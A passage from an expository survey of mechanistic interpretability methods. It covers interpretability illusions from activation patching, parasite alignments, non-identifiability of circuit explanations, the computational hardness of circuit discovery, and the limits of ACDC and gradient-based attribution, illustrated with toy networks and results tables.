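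Grant and colleagues present this as a first step. The method reduces both harmless and pernicious departures, and a small departure can still activate a hidden pathway. The average can also be an unnatural state. In the toy network, the two kinds of state for a distance of 7 average to (3.5, 3.5), which no input produces.

### A direction that borrows its signal

A fiercer argument concerns swaps along a single direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a swap can have exactly the predicted effect without finding the place where the network keeps the information. Their smallest example has one input, x, and three hidden units:

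p = x, q = 0, r = x

y = 2q + r

The output always equals the input x, which reaches it only through r. The unit p also copies the input, but it has no effect on the output. The output would respond strongly to q, but q is always 0. The table shows the effect of replacing values in a run on input 1 with those from a run on input 5.

| Patched | p | q | r | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
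| r | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| p and q, both in full | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| the diagonal between p and q | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last row can be explained on a graph with p on the horizontal axis and q on the vertical axis. The two runs are at (1, 0) and (5, 0). Changing p alone doesn't affect the output, and ordinary inputs never change q. A swap along the diagonal sets p + q to 5, its value in the run on 5, and keeps p − q at 1, its value in the run on 1. This moves the state to (3, 2). The difference in p between the runs has therefore changed q to a value it never has on ordinary inputs, which raises the output by 4. Makelov and colleagues call the p direction disconnected and the q direction dormant. They call the result an illusion because the researcher seems to have found where the network stores x.

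They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They looked for a direction that holds the position of the repeated name, both in an MLP layer that earlier research had found unimportant for the task and in the residual stream just after it. The table gives the average share of the margin that each swap removed. A share above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

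| Patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| everything there | −8% | 123.6% |
| the learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| the learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The three results are similar in the residual stream, but in the MLP layer the learned direction removes nearly half the margin, while swapping the whole layer slightly increases it. Such a layer has many disconnected directions, because the next weights turn its 3,072 activations into only 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

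Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They first apply the test in the table's last row to r, the unit that the network in the small example plainly uses to compute its output. The output ignores part of r's direction too. With that part removed, the swap from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so r's direction fails the test even though it is faithful.

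This figure, however, depends on whether the test restores a direction's length after removing part of it. The test that Makelov and colleagues describe restores the length to 1. The output is then 5 and r passes, although Wu and colleagues expected it to do even worse. The diagonal also passes, because this network's output depends on only one direction, and the test reduces both r and the diagonal to that direction. If the length isn't restored, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect and r only 20%. Neither version of the test ranks r above the diagonal, so Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't identify the faithful direction here. In GPT-2 the output of the next weights depends on 768 dimensions, so there are more directions for the test to distinguish.

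They argue more broadly that the activations that inputs produce need not match the directions that later weights use, so even a good representation will usually have a disconnected part. Which directions count as separate units also depends partly on how we describe the network. If we rotate the axes of the small network's hidden layer, the diagonal can play the role of r. Makelov and colleagues concede this for their example, but reply that in GPT-2 the same redescription would have to mix the MLP layer with the residual stream that bypasses it, and those are separate parts of the model.

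Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The swap in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the swap in the residual stream. They interpret the low rate as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts of a model usually contribute to an answer, and that three parts with effects of this size would together reliably change it.

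The two sides agree about the arithmetic, and both accept the direction in the residual stream. (Geiger, a co-author of the reply, is also a co-author of the 2024 version of the paper it criticises.) They disagree about whether a route that ordinary inputs don't use is part of the network's causal structure. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported example of such a route as an interesting discovery about that structure. The MLP layer could also hold two real signals that cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that nearly every such layer would contain a matching pair. For someone who wants to know how GPT-2 chooses "Mary", the −8% matters most, because it shows that the layer as a whole does not pass on the position of the name in these sentences.

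Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison with the whole into a general check. They prove that if we split a state into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of swapping each part add up to approximately the effect of swapping the whole. In the small network, swapping along the diagonal between p and q raises the output by 4, swapping along the other diagonal lowers it by 4, and swapping both units in full leaves it unchanged. So when a part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must have the opposite effect, and the larger effect is not evidence that the part isolates the concept better.

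The usual training objective for distributed alignment search rewards ever larger effects, so it favours such parts. When Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, judged film reviews, swapping one learned direction just before the output moved the answer 3.0 times as far as replacing the entire input. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the objective, so that it rewarded matching the effect of replacing the input, and most of the excess disappeared. Even the direction that both sides accept in GPT-2 scored 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream, so training may have inflated its effect somewhat too.

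### Editing a fact where the model does not keep it

A dormant route may also explain how editing a layer could change a model's answer about a fact that was not stored there. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to locate facts in a language model, then changed them by editing the weights of a single MLP layer. Such an edit can make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" while changing its other answers as little as possible. Its success does not by itself confirm that the fact was stored in that layer.

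Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the layers where causal tracing locates a fact did not predict which layers were best for editing it. Edits succeeded even in layers where, according to causal tracing, the fact was not stored.

Later that year, Makelov and colleagues proposed a mechanism. The edit adds a fixed vector to the layer's output, scaled by how strongly the layer's activations match a pattern for the subject, here the Eiffel Tower. They showed that in many middle layers of GPT-2 XL, an intervention along one direction of the layer's activations has nearly the same effect. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention always raised the probability of the new answer by less than 0.001. The edit can therefore use activity that doesn't normally affect the output to detect the subject, and send the new answer along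 a dormant route. This requires a layer from which the new answer can still reach the output, but that layer need not have supplied the old answer.

They also learned directions that swap one fact for another, such as Rome for Paris. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may only produce one particular answer. This criticism of the swaps is fair, but the analysis of the edits does not depend on them. Other researchers have found that editing one fact often fails to change the facts that should follow from it. We would expect this if an edit bypasses the model's usual way of recalling the fact, though it could have other causes.

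### Unrelated directions that pass the test

Training on many examples and testing on new ones, as Wu and colleagues recommend, does not remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes alignments that pass such tests by joining two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs by some property and one that steers the output. The paper gives the example of an imagined copy of a language model with one extra unit, which records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine and has no outgoing connections. The copy behaves exactly like the original, but a swap along the diagonal between this unit and the direction that controls the verb makes the subject's gender determine whether the model writes "is" or "are".

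Real models have no such added unit, but they have directions that separate masculine from feminine subjects. Sutter and colleagues trained alignments on a rule that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are", which no competent model of English follows. They allowed a rotation of the activations, as in ordinary distributed alignment search, plus some stretching within two dimensions. On new sentences, the best swap in Qwen2-1.5B multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17. They could also impose the rule on Pythia-1B. In GPT-2 Medium, a rotation alone worked as well as the more flexible method, multiplying the odds by about 12.

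Nobody would propose that rule as an explanation of a model, so finding it misleads no one. The same team's second case is more worrying because researchers had seriously proposed the hypothesis. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with more than 99% accuracy, and it might do so by keeping track of whether to carry a one. For example, 27 + 64 needs a carry, but 18 + 11 does not. If a swap transfers "no carry" from the second problem to the first, the model should answer 81 instead of 91. Rotations alone did not achieve this. After training on 34,400 pairs, swaps with the extra stretching gave the predicted answer for at least 96.6% of 1,000 new pairs.

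Sutter and colleagues then trained the same kind of alignment to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 in turn, instead of by 10. Every version reached at least 96.6% accuracy. Carrying a one can't change a sum by any of these amounts, so high accuracy on the version with 10 is poor evidence that the model carries in this way.

Two further checks supported the same conclusion. First, they removed the two dimensions that the alignment used. The model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. They acknowledge that self-repair could hide some of the loss. Second, they moved the activations to points across these two dimensions and mapped the resulting answers. Problems with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. They repeated the mapping in Pythia-1B for a rule the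 model does follow, that singular subjects take "is" and plural ones take "are". There the two directions coincided, and singular and plural sentences each lay in the region that produces their own verb form.

Comparing altered activations with natural ones may not catch these cases, because the model may use the steering direction all the time. A swap may then produce a state that is common in the model but never arises from these particular inputs. The notion of a parasite is also less precise than the experiments. It requires the two directions to be causally independent, and Sutter and colleagues define causal independence only informally. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated in English, but a carry and the tens digit should be related, so the conclusion about addition depends on the additional checks. Those checks are evidence against this alignment, but the model may still represent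 the carry in a more complicated form.

### Unnatural activity in brains

Microstimulation and optogenetics can also produce unnatural activity, and neuroscientists have fewer ways to deal with it. In *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code* (2017), Jazayeri and Afraz describe a space in which each neuron's activity is one axis. Natural activity occupies only part of this space, and stimulation can push activity outside that part. So when stimulating the frontal eye fields makes a monkey's eyes jump, the neurons downstream may be responding to a pattern they would otherwise never receive.

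Neuroscientists can record natural activity first and choose stimulation that resembles it, but they can compare the two only in the neurons they record. In an artificial network, researchers can compare every unit. They can list the units that became active only because of the intervention, or hold a suspected hidden pathway at its ordinary value and rerun the network to see whether the effect survives. Splitting a direction into the part that affects later units and the part that doesn't requires the exact weights, which wiring diagrams of brains don't provide. Swapping the whole state for comparison, or training an alignment towards an absurd answer, requires control over every unit and thousands of identical repetitions.

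Even so, we have no complete list of a language model's ordinary inputs. We can prove that h1 and h2 are never positive together because the toy network has only two short equations. For a unit in GPT-2, a researcher can usually report only that it was inactive on all the text they tried.

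## Do interventions single out one explanation?

Two incompatible explanations may predict an intervention's effect equally well, even when the intervention causes no unnatural activity and the experimenter measures the effect exactly. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence and meets the stated criteria.

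*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines identifiability in terms of three choices researchers make: which questions an explanation must answer, which explanations are admissible, and how to score a wrong answer. An explanation is identifiable if it alone has the lowest average error among the admissible ones. Researchers may agree beforehand to ignore some differences between explanations, such as a rotation of the axes. Identifiability therefore depends on the questions as well as the network, and someone who asks too few questions may have no unique explanation even with unlimited data.

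### Three circuits for one network

The smallest example is a redundant pair, two parts where removing either one alone doesn't change the output. The parts, A and B, both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1. The output Y is 1 if A or B is 1, so Y always equals X. The allowed explanations are circuits containing A, B, both, or neither. Each circuit predicts Y by holding the parts outside it at 0, even when an intervention sets them to another value.

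| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| circuit with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| circuit with A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| circuit with B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the four circuits are perfect on ordinary runs. A common rule is to choose the smallest, but A and B are the same size. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between them. Here, choosing the smallest also rules out the circuit with both parts, the only one that predicts the last two columns correctly.

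Those columns show interventions on single parts, and each amounts to patching in a value from a run on X = 1. Lesions also help distinguish between explanations. If X is 1 and the experimenter sets A to 0, the circuit with A alone would output 0, but the network still outputs 1.

If one of the admissible explanations is exactly right, adding questions can only reduce the number of candidates. We knew which questions to add for this network, but nobody knows that beforehand for a large network, where one route may back up another on only some inputs.

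### Counting every explanation

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that a computer could search through the possible explanations and count those that passed the usual tests. One strategy was to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts compute, as researchers did for the task with Mary and John. The other was to start from an algorithm and look for parts of the network that match its variables when activations are swapped, as in distributed alignment search.

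Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in the network on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to assign a logic gate to each unit, and often several gates fitted. For example, if a unit adds two inputs, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes OR if we count anything above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we count only values above 1.5. Either label is acceptable as long as the later units can be interpreted consistently with it. The 85 circuits had 535.8 interpretations each on average, 45,543 in total.

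For the other strategy, Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR, such as "x1 or x2, but not both" and "x1 without x2, or x2 without x1", and tried two from the list. They found 159 alignments that scored perfectly on interchange interventions, including some for each of the two formulas they tried.

The 159 alignments are harder to dismiss than the 85 circuits because they passed a test by intervention, while the circuits passed only the weaker test, on ordinary runs. Some of the alignments may not conflict, since Méloux and colleagues count one algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, and a network can hold two copies of a variable. But two different algorithms that both pass do conflict.

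As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates, so networks with many tasks may have fewer alternative explanations. However, in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

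### How much of a group is needed

Although nobody can list every explanation of a language model, Yavuz listed every subset of a small group of units in response to a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. The model Qwen3-32B had answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Goodfire removed 18 units connected with the film, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random units from the same layers left it at 0.91. The comparison shows that the group matters, but not whether the model needs all 18 units or whether other units would do as well.

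Yavuz used three smaller models and 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" A model has to get from the film to Simba, then from Simba to Scar. The models could answer only about half of the questions, and Yavuz studied only those. For each one, Yavuz chose 12 units and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", to try to make the model prefer the intermediate answer, "Simba". Patching 12 random units instead never changed the preferred answer.

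Twelve units have 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz tested them all.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| questions studied | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| questions where all 12 units flip the answer | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| smallest set that flips it: range | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| smallest set for the Lion King question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| questions with two flipping sets that share no unit | 3 | 7 | 7 |

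So the full group was rarely necessary. In 17 of the 28 cases where it flipped the answer, two sets with no members in common could each flip it too. Such pairs were more common when the model was unsure, existing in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4 but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs testing on new data.

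The units' effects roughly added up, and additive effects alone would produce much the same pattern. If intervening on each of 12 units lowers the margin by 0.5 and the margin is 1.8, any four units flip the answer, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If the margin is 3.2, it takes seven units, and any two sets of seven out of 12 must overlap. Two sets that share no unit may therefore be parts of one joint effect rather than rival mechanisms. Their existence is still evidence against calling either set *the* mechanism.

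The groups were at least specific to their questions. When Yavuz reworded a question, the subsets kept almost the same ranking. When Yavuz used the same 12 units to change the answer to a different question, giving them activations from that question's first step, they typically removed only 9% to 18% of the margin, compared with 152% to 189% on their own question. This is a better result than in Yavuz's study of capital cities, where the chosen units seemed to hold nothing specific to any question. But activations from an unrelated question also removed 85% to 92% of the margin, so much of the effect came from disrupting "Scar" rather than from supplying "Simba". All these results concern 12 units that Yavuz had selected, at the last token only, and other units in the models might do the same.

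### An alignment for any algorithm

Yavuz and Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations among units. Distributed alignment search looks among directions, and could in principle also look among curved shapes, because the definition of causal abstraction allows them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that unless the alignment is restricted, the test cannot distinguish between algorithms that solve the same task. Under five assumptions, any network can be aligned with any algorithm that solves the same task so that every interchange intervention gives the predicted result.

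The assumptions are fairly mild. The possible inputs must be ones that can be listed one by one, as texts can, and every layer must keep different inputs distinct. For each possible output, every layer must have some activation that leads to it. The network must also solve the task and have enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, the proof works because an activation that belongs to only one input identifies that input. A flexible enough alignment can recover the input from the activation, compute the value the algorithm's variable would have, and assign that value to the activation. When a swap combines values from two runs, the alignment can map the combination to an activation that produces the predicted output. The alignment then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

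The toy network shows why the second assumption matters. Suppose we hypothesize that its hidden layer stores x1 and x2 separately and that the output is the distance between them. If we replace x1 in a run on (5, 2) with x1 from a run on (9, 6), the output should then be 7. But both inputs produce the hidden state (3, 0), so swapping any part of one for the same part of the other changes nothing, and the output stays 3. No alignment can make the hypothesis fit, because x1 and x2 can't be recovered from the hidden state. By contrast, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps all its inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding.

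The theorem guarantees only that such an alignment exists, so they also tried to learn one. On the task with two pairs of shapes, they compared alignments with single units, alignments by rotation, and a flexible alignment computed by a small neural network. With rotations, the three-step recipe fitted the early layers of a trained network much better than the last layer, which seems to show where the network carries out those steps. With the flexible alignment, the recipe fitted every layer almost perfectly, and it scored above 80% even in an untrained network with random weights.

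The same happened on the task with Mary and John in Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The hypothesis was that a variable records the order of the names. With the flexible alignment, untrained models of every size scored 100%. The two smallest models never learned the task after full training, but the algorithm could be aligned with them too. The fifth assumption was therefore not needed in practice. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained large model, and their scores rose roughly as the model learned the task.

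One algorithm, which copies the first shape and computes the answer from the copy, stayed near 50% with every kind of alignment, about what guessing would give. Sutter and colleagues think their flexible alignment was too small to fit it. Learned alignments therefore cannot yet fit everything the theorem allows, but this limit gives little protection against a false match when a hypothesis is easy to fit.

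### Which alignments to allow

An obvious remedy is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that some such choice is unavoidable. On their account, a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted translations between the two. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had earlier raised the same problem for physical systems in general. They argued that if any mapping from physical states to a program's states is allowed, the claim that a system runs the program becomes trivial.

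Geiger and colleagues illustrate the choice with a circuit for the task with two pairs of shapes. The circuit stores whether the first pair matches, then works out the final answer from all four shapes in a single step. No part of it stores whether the second pair matches. But the second pair matches exactly when the stored value and the final answer agree, so we can also describe the circuit as checking each pair and comparing the results. This description preserves every cause and effect, but interventions that are simple in one description can be strange in the other. To set "the first pair matches" to "false" and leave the second pair alone, the experimenter must also replace the original circuit's formula for the final answer. Whether the circuit really checks the second pair depends on whether we accept replacing the formula as a legitimate intervention.

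Linear maps are a reasonable working choice, because later layers begin by taking weighted sums and can easily use linearly represented information. In August 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly, although researchers had found such cases in small networks. Sutter and colleagues, however, cite strong evidence that some concepts are not represented linearly. If they are right, considering only linear maps will make researchers miss real structure. This restriction also doesn't exclude every false match. Sutter and colleagues later imposed the invented rule about masculine and feminine subjects using alignments that combined a rotation with some stretching, which is still linear.

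### New cases and random networks

Testing an alignment on new cases catches some false alignments. Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible alignment on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with other names, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names. But it had done well on new sentences with familiar names, and the alignments for false rules about gender and carrying also passed on new examples. The new cases therefore have to differ from the training cases in a way that matters to the hypothesis.

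Geiger and colleagues connect generalisation with another problem, that the best-fitting algorithm may not be the one we want. Suppose a network checks pairs of shapes correctly except for one pair, which it wrongly treats as matching. An algorithm with an exception for that pair fits the network perfectly, unlike the plain algorithm. Yet many people would say that the network runs the plain algorithm and misrepresents one pair. This means preferring the less accurate description, perhaps because it is simpler and simpler descriptions tend to predict better in other cases.

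Comparison with random networks is a different safeguard, and it gives *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* its name. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests. The paper recommends running every method on networks that can't contain the mechanism in question, such as copies with random weights. If B such copies are analysed and k of them score at least as high as the real network, then

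p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

is a valid measure of how surprising the real score is. With 20 copies and none scoring as high, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

The effect on familiar results can be large. The paper trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an early language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. No calculation is needed for the flexible alignments, because a trained model's score of 100% is no evidence for the hypothesis if untrained models also score 100%.

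This test rules out explanations that would fit almost anything, but it can't distinguish between A and B in the redundant pair, because both carry the input to the output.

### Living with several explanations

When several explanations fit the evidence, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. For the redundant pair on ordinary runs, researchers would report that either route is enough. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists can describe classical mechanics using Lagrange's formulation or Hamilton's, which have different basic quantities but give the same predictions. Any explanation that works may satisfy someone who only wants to predict or control a network, but someone who claims to have found *the* algorithm needs evidence that excludes the others.

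Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models share an interpretation without having to choose one. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, which should leave any correct interpretation intact. Then they check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. If they find no difference in resemblance, they treat the two models as equivalent.

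They tested this on transformers that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs of different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting and a counting algorithm averaged 0.01. On the task with Mary and John, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

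The agreement is less independent than it looks, because Sun and Toneva relied on the circuits those earlier researchers had found to decide which parts of GPT-2 and Pythia they could safely alter. If many circuits fit, it is also uncertain which parts are unimportant.

### Stating the assumptions

Researchers can at least state their assumptions. A claim based on patching, for example, usually assumes that the patch does not open a dormant route and that the circuit includes every route that matters. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether ten well-known papers stated such assumptions. None had a section on them, though six discussed some. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what would make the inference valid, and three did so in part. The two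 that distinguished the score from the causal claim were both about how the methods fail.

Lin and Liu picked the ten papers themselves and one person coded them, so the counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole. The coding is also strict. It lists no test that could have refuted the claims in the paper on the Mary and John circuit, although that paper reports a search for sets of heads that exposed gaps in the circuit. Lin and Liu extended the audit to 30 papers and again found no section on assumptions, but the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal such a section. Their recommendation, which doesn't depend on the counts, is that authors say whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain what would follow if an assumption failed.

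Asiaee addresses a different weakness, the uncertainty of the scores. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of tests beforehand. If the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, the interval will miss the true score more than 5% of the time. Asiaee therefore uses intervals that remain valid however often the researcher looks. With 2,000 tests, a simple interval for a score between 0 and 1 extends about 0.03 either side of the estimate if the number of tests was fixed beforehand, and about 0.07 if the researcher may stop at any time. A method that accounts for how much the results vary reduced the 0.07 to about 0.005 for circuits in GPT-2 small.

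A certificate of this kind holds only for the population of interventions the researcher specifies. Asiaee simplified a network that reads handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When the tests swapped each of those units with a probability of 0.1, the best simplified version agreed with the original 99.0% of the time. With a probability of 0.5, it agreed only 68.9%.

On the task with Mary and John, restoring a circuit of three heads in a corrupt run recovered 96.4% of the margin on average, and restoring one of 13 heads recovered 97.2%. The method certified that the true figure is at least 95% for both circuits, after 840 tests of the smaller and 357 of the larger. Asiaee states that the method reliably estimates a score but does not establish whether an explanation captures the network's causal structure. More tests of the same kind would make both percentages more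 precise but would not show which of the ten additional heads belong in the explanation.

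## How many interventions would a complete explanation need?

Asiaee needed only a few hundred tests to certify the score of one circuit. Discovering everything that interventions could reveal about a network would take far more, because the effect of removing several parts together may not be predictable from the effects of removing each one. Each part can be present or removed, so n parts have 2ⁿ subsets. Yavuz could test every subset of 12 units because there are only 4,096, but 300 units have more subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe.

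GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 units in its MLP layers. The table assumes a computer that can run the model 1,000 times a second.

| Units removed together | Number of sets | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| one | 307,200 | 5 minutes |
| two | 47 billion | a year and a half |
| three | 4.8 million billion | 150,000 years |
| any number | a number with more than 92,000 digits | |

These figures are for a single input and a single replacement value. Intervening on larger parts makes the count manageable, since the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form only 10,296 pairs, but an explanation in terms of heads does not explain what happens inside each head.

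If the effects of single parts added up, ablating each of the n parts once would be enough to predict the effect of removing any set of them. If parts interacted only in pairs, 12 single ablations and 66 paired ones would be enough for all 4,096 subsets of Yavuz's units. But suppose Y is 1 whenever A, B or C is 1, and all three are 1. Removing all three makes Y 0, but removing any one or two changes nothing, so someone who had tested only single parts and pairs would wrongly predict that removing all three has no effect. Nobody knows in advance how large the largest such group in a language model is. Sampling combinations at random, as Fakhar and Hilgetag did for Shapley values, gives good estimates of each part's average effect but can easily miss a particular group of three.

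Researchers have the network's weights, though, so a clever enough algorithm might use them to find which combinations matter without trying every one.

### Which questions have no fast general method

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked which questions about circuits an efficient algorithm could answer given the whole network. They studied plain layered networks like the toy one and treated every unit as a part. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size n, such as n² or n³. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and nearly all computer scientists expect that none exists.

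One question Adolfi and colleagues study is whether a network contains a circuit of at most u units that gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input. This is NP-hard, although a proposed circuit is easy to check with a single run. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, even checking becomes hard. Fifty true-or-false inputs already have more than a million billion combinations. They prove that this version belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder still. Adolfi and colleagues think the difference between the two versions partly explains why some circuits pass every test on one dataset and then fail on other inputs.

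| What the researcher wants to find | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| a circuit of limited size that works on its own | hard | harder still |
| a limited set of units whose removal changes the output | hard | hard |
| a limited set of units to patch so that the output becomes a chosen one | hard | hard |
| a limited set of units that overlaps every working circuit | hard | hard |
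| a working circuit of any size, with one unit it can't do without | efficient | open |
| units that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | efficient | open |

Searching for circuits would be more practical if the computation grew steeply only with some quantity that researchers could keep small. Trying every circuit of at most k units takes roughly nᵏ tests, which is feasible for k = 2 in a small network but not for k = 10. Adolfi and colleagues show that, on standard assumptions, no algorithm for the first problem in the table can keep k out of the exponent of n on every network. Restricting the search to networks with few layers doesn't remove this difficulty. Checking whether a chosen group of units can lose any few of its members without harm is more manageable, because the steep growth in computation depends only on the size of the group. Yavuz's exhaustive tests on 12 units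 were feasible for the same reason.

The hard searches remain hard even when an approximate answer is acceptable. Adolfi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a working circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest one, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size. They also rule out efficient algorithms that are right in all but a few cases, and efficient algorithms that make random choices and are right with high probability.

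The efficient search in the fifth row of the table is close to what researchers do in practice. If we remove the units one after another, in any order, the output is right at the start and, we may assume, wrong once every unit is gone, so at some step it must become wrong. The units present just before that step form a working circuit, and that circuit needs the unit removed at that step. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a step in about 19 tests for 307,200 units.

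However, the circuit may contain many units that do nothing. Suppose a network consists of the redundant pair A and B and 100 idle units, and we remove A first, then B, then the rest. The output changes when we remove B, so the method returns B together with all 100 idle units. It guarantees only that B matters to this circuit. If we had removed B before A, it would have guaranteed the same about A.

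The hardness results all concern the worst case. They show that no efficient algorithm succeeds on every possible network, but one could still succeed on every network anyone has trained. They also don't establish how long the search would take for a particular network of a fixed size. When the inputs are given, several of the hard problems can be translated into Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. This problem is also NP-hard, but existing programs often solve large practical examples of it.

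Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, but they doubt it, because existing search methods often give conflicting results and find circuits that don't behave like the model. This evidence is indirect, since a poor method can also fail on an easy problem. A useful explanation also doesn't have to be the smallest possible. Wang and colleagues never showed that their 26 heads were the fewest needed, but people still learned a good deal from the circuit.

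### Pruning and its blind spots

Conmy and colleagues automated part of this work in 2023 with a method called ACDC (automatic circuit discovery). It starts with all the connections between a model's parts and works backwards from the output, replacing the value passing along each connection with the value from a corrupt prompt. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection. GPT-2 small has roughly 32,000 connections between its heads and MLP layers, so one pass takes about 32,000 tests, whereas testing every combination of connections would take about 2 to the power of 32,000.

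ACDC needs fewer interventions because it never retests a connection. When two connections are redundant, it deletes the first one it tests, because the other compensates, and then has to keep the other. The finished circuit therefore doesn't show the redundancy. Small contributions can also disappear. If the threshold is 0.1 and ten connections each add 0.08 to a score of 0.8, each deletion lowers the score by less than the threshold, so ACDC removes all ten and the score falls to zero.

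Adolfi and colleagues point out that because ACDC runs efficiently, it is unlikely to solve the problems they proved hard. It can find a circuit that contains at least one part the circuit needs to work, but that may also contain many superfluous parts. They think this explains why ACDC's results vary so much with the task and the settings.

### Estimating every effect at once

Even 32,000 runs is a lot for a large model, so many researchers estimate the effects instead of measuring them. The estimate uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output rises as an activation rises from its present value. For a patch,

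effect ≈ (new activation − old activation) × gradient.

The backward pass used in training computes gradients for all of a network's parts at once. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass are therefore enough to estimate the effect of patching each unit in GPT-2 XL, whereas actually patching them one at a time would take 307,200 runs.

The estimate assumes that the network's output changes linearly near its current state, and it fails where the change is nonlinear. In the original toy network, the sums that enter the two ReLUs are x1 − x2 and x2 − x1. They are 3 and −3 on the input (5, 2), and −3 and 3 on (2, 5). Suppose we patch these sums, one at a time, from the run on (2, 5) into the run on (5, 2).

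| Patched | Change in the sum | Gradient | Estimated effect on y | Actual effect on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sum entering h1 | −6 | 1 | −6 | −3 |
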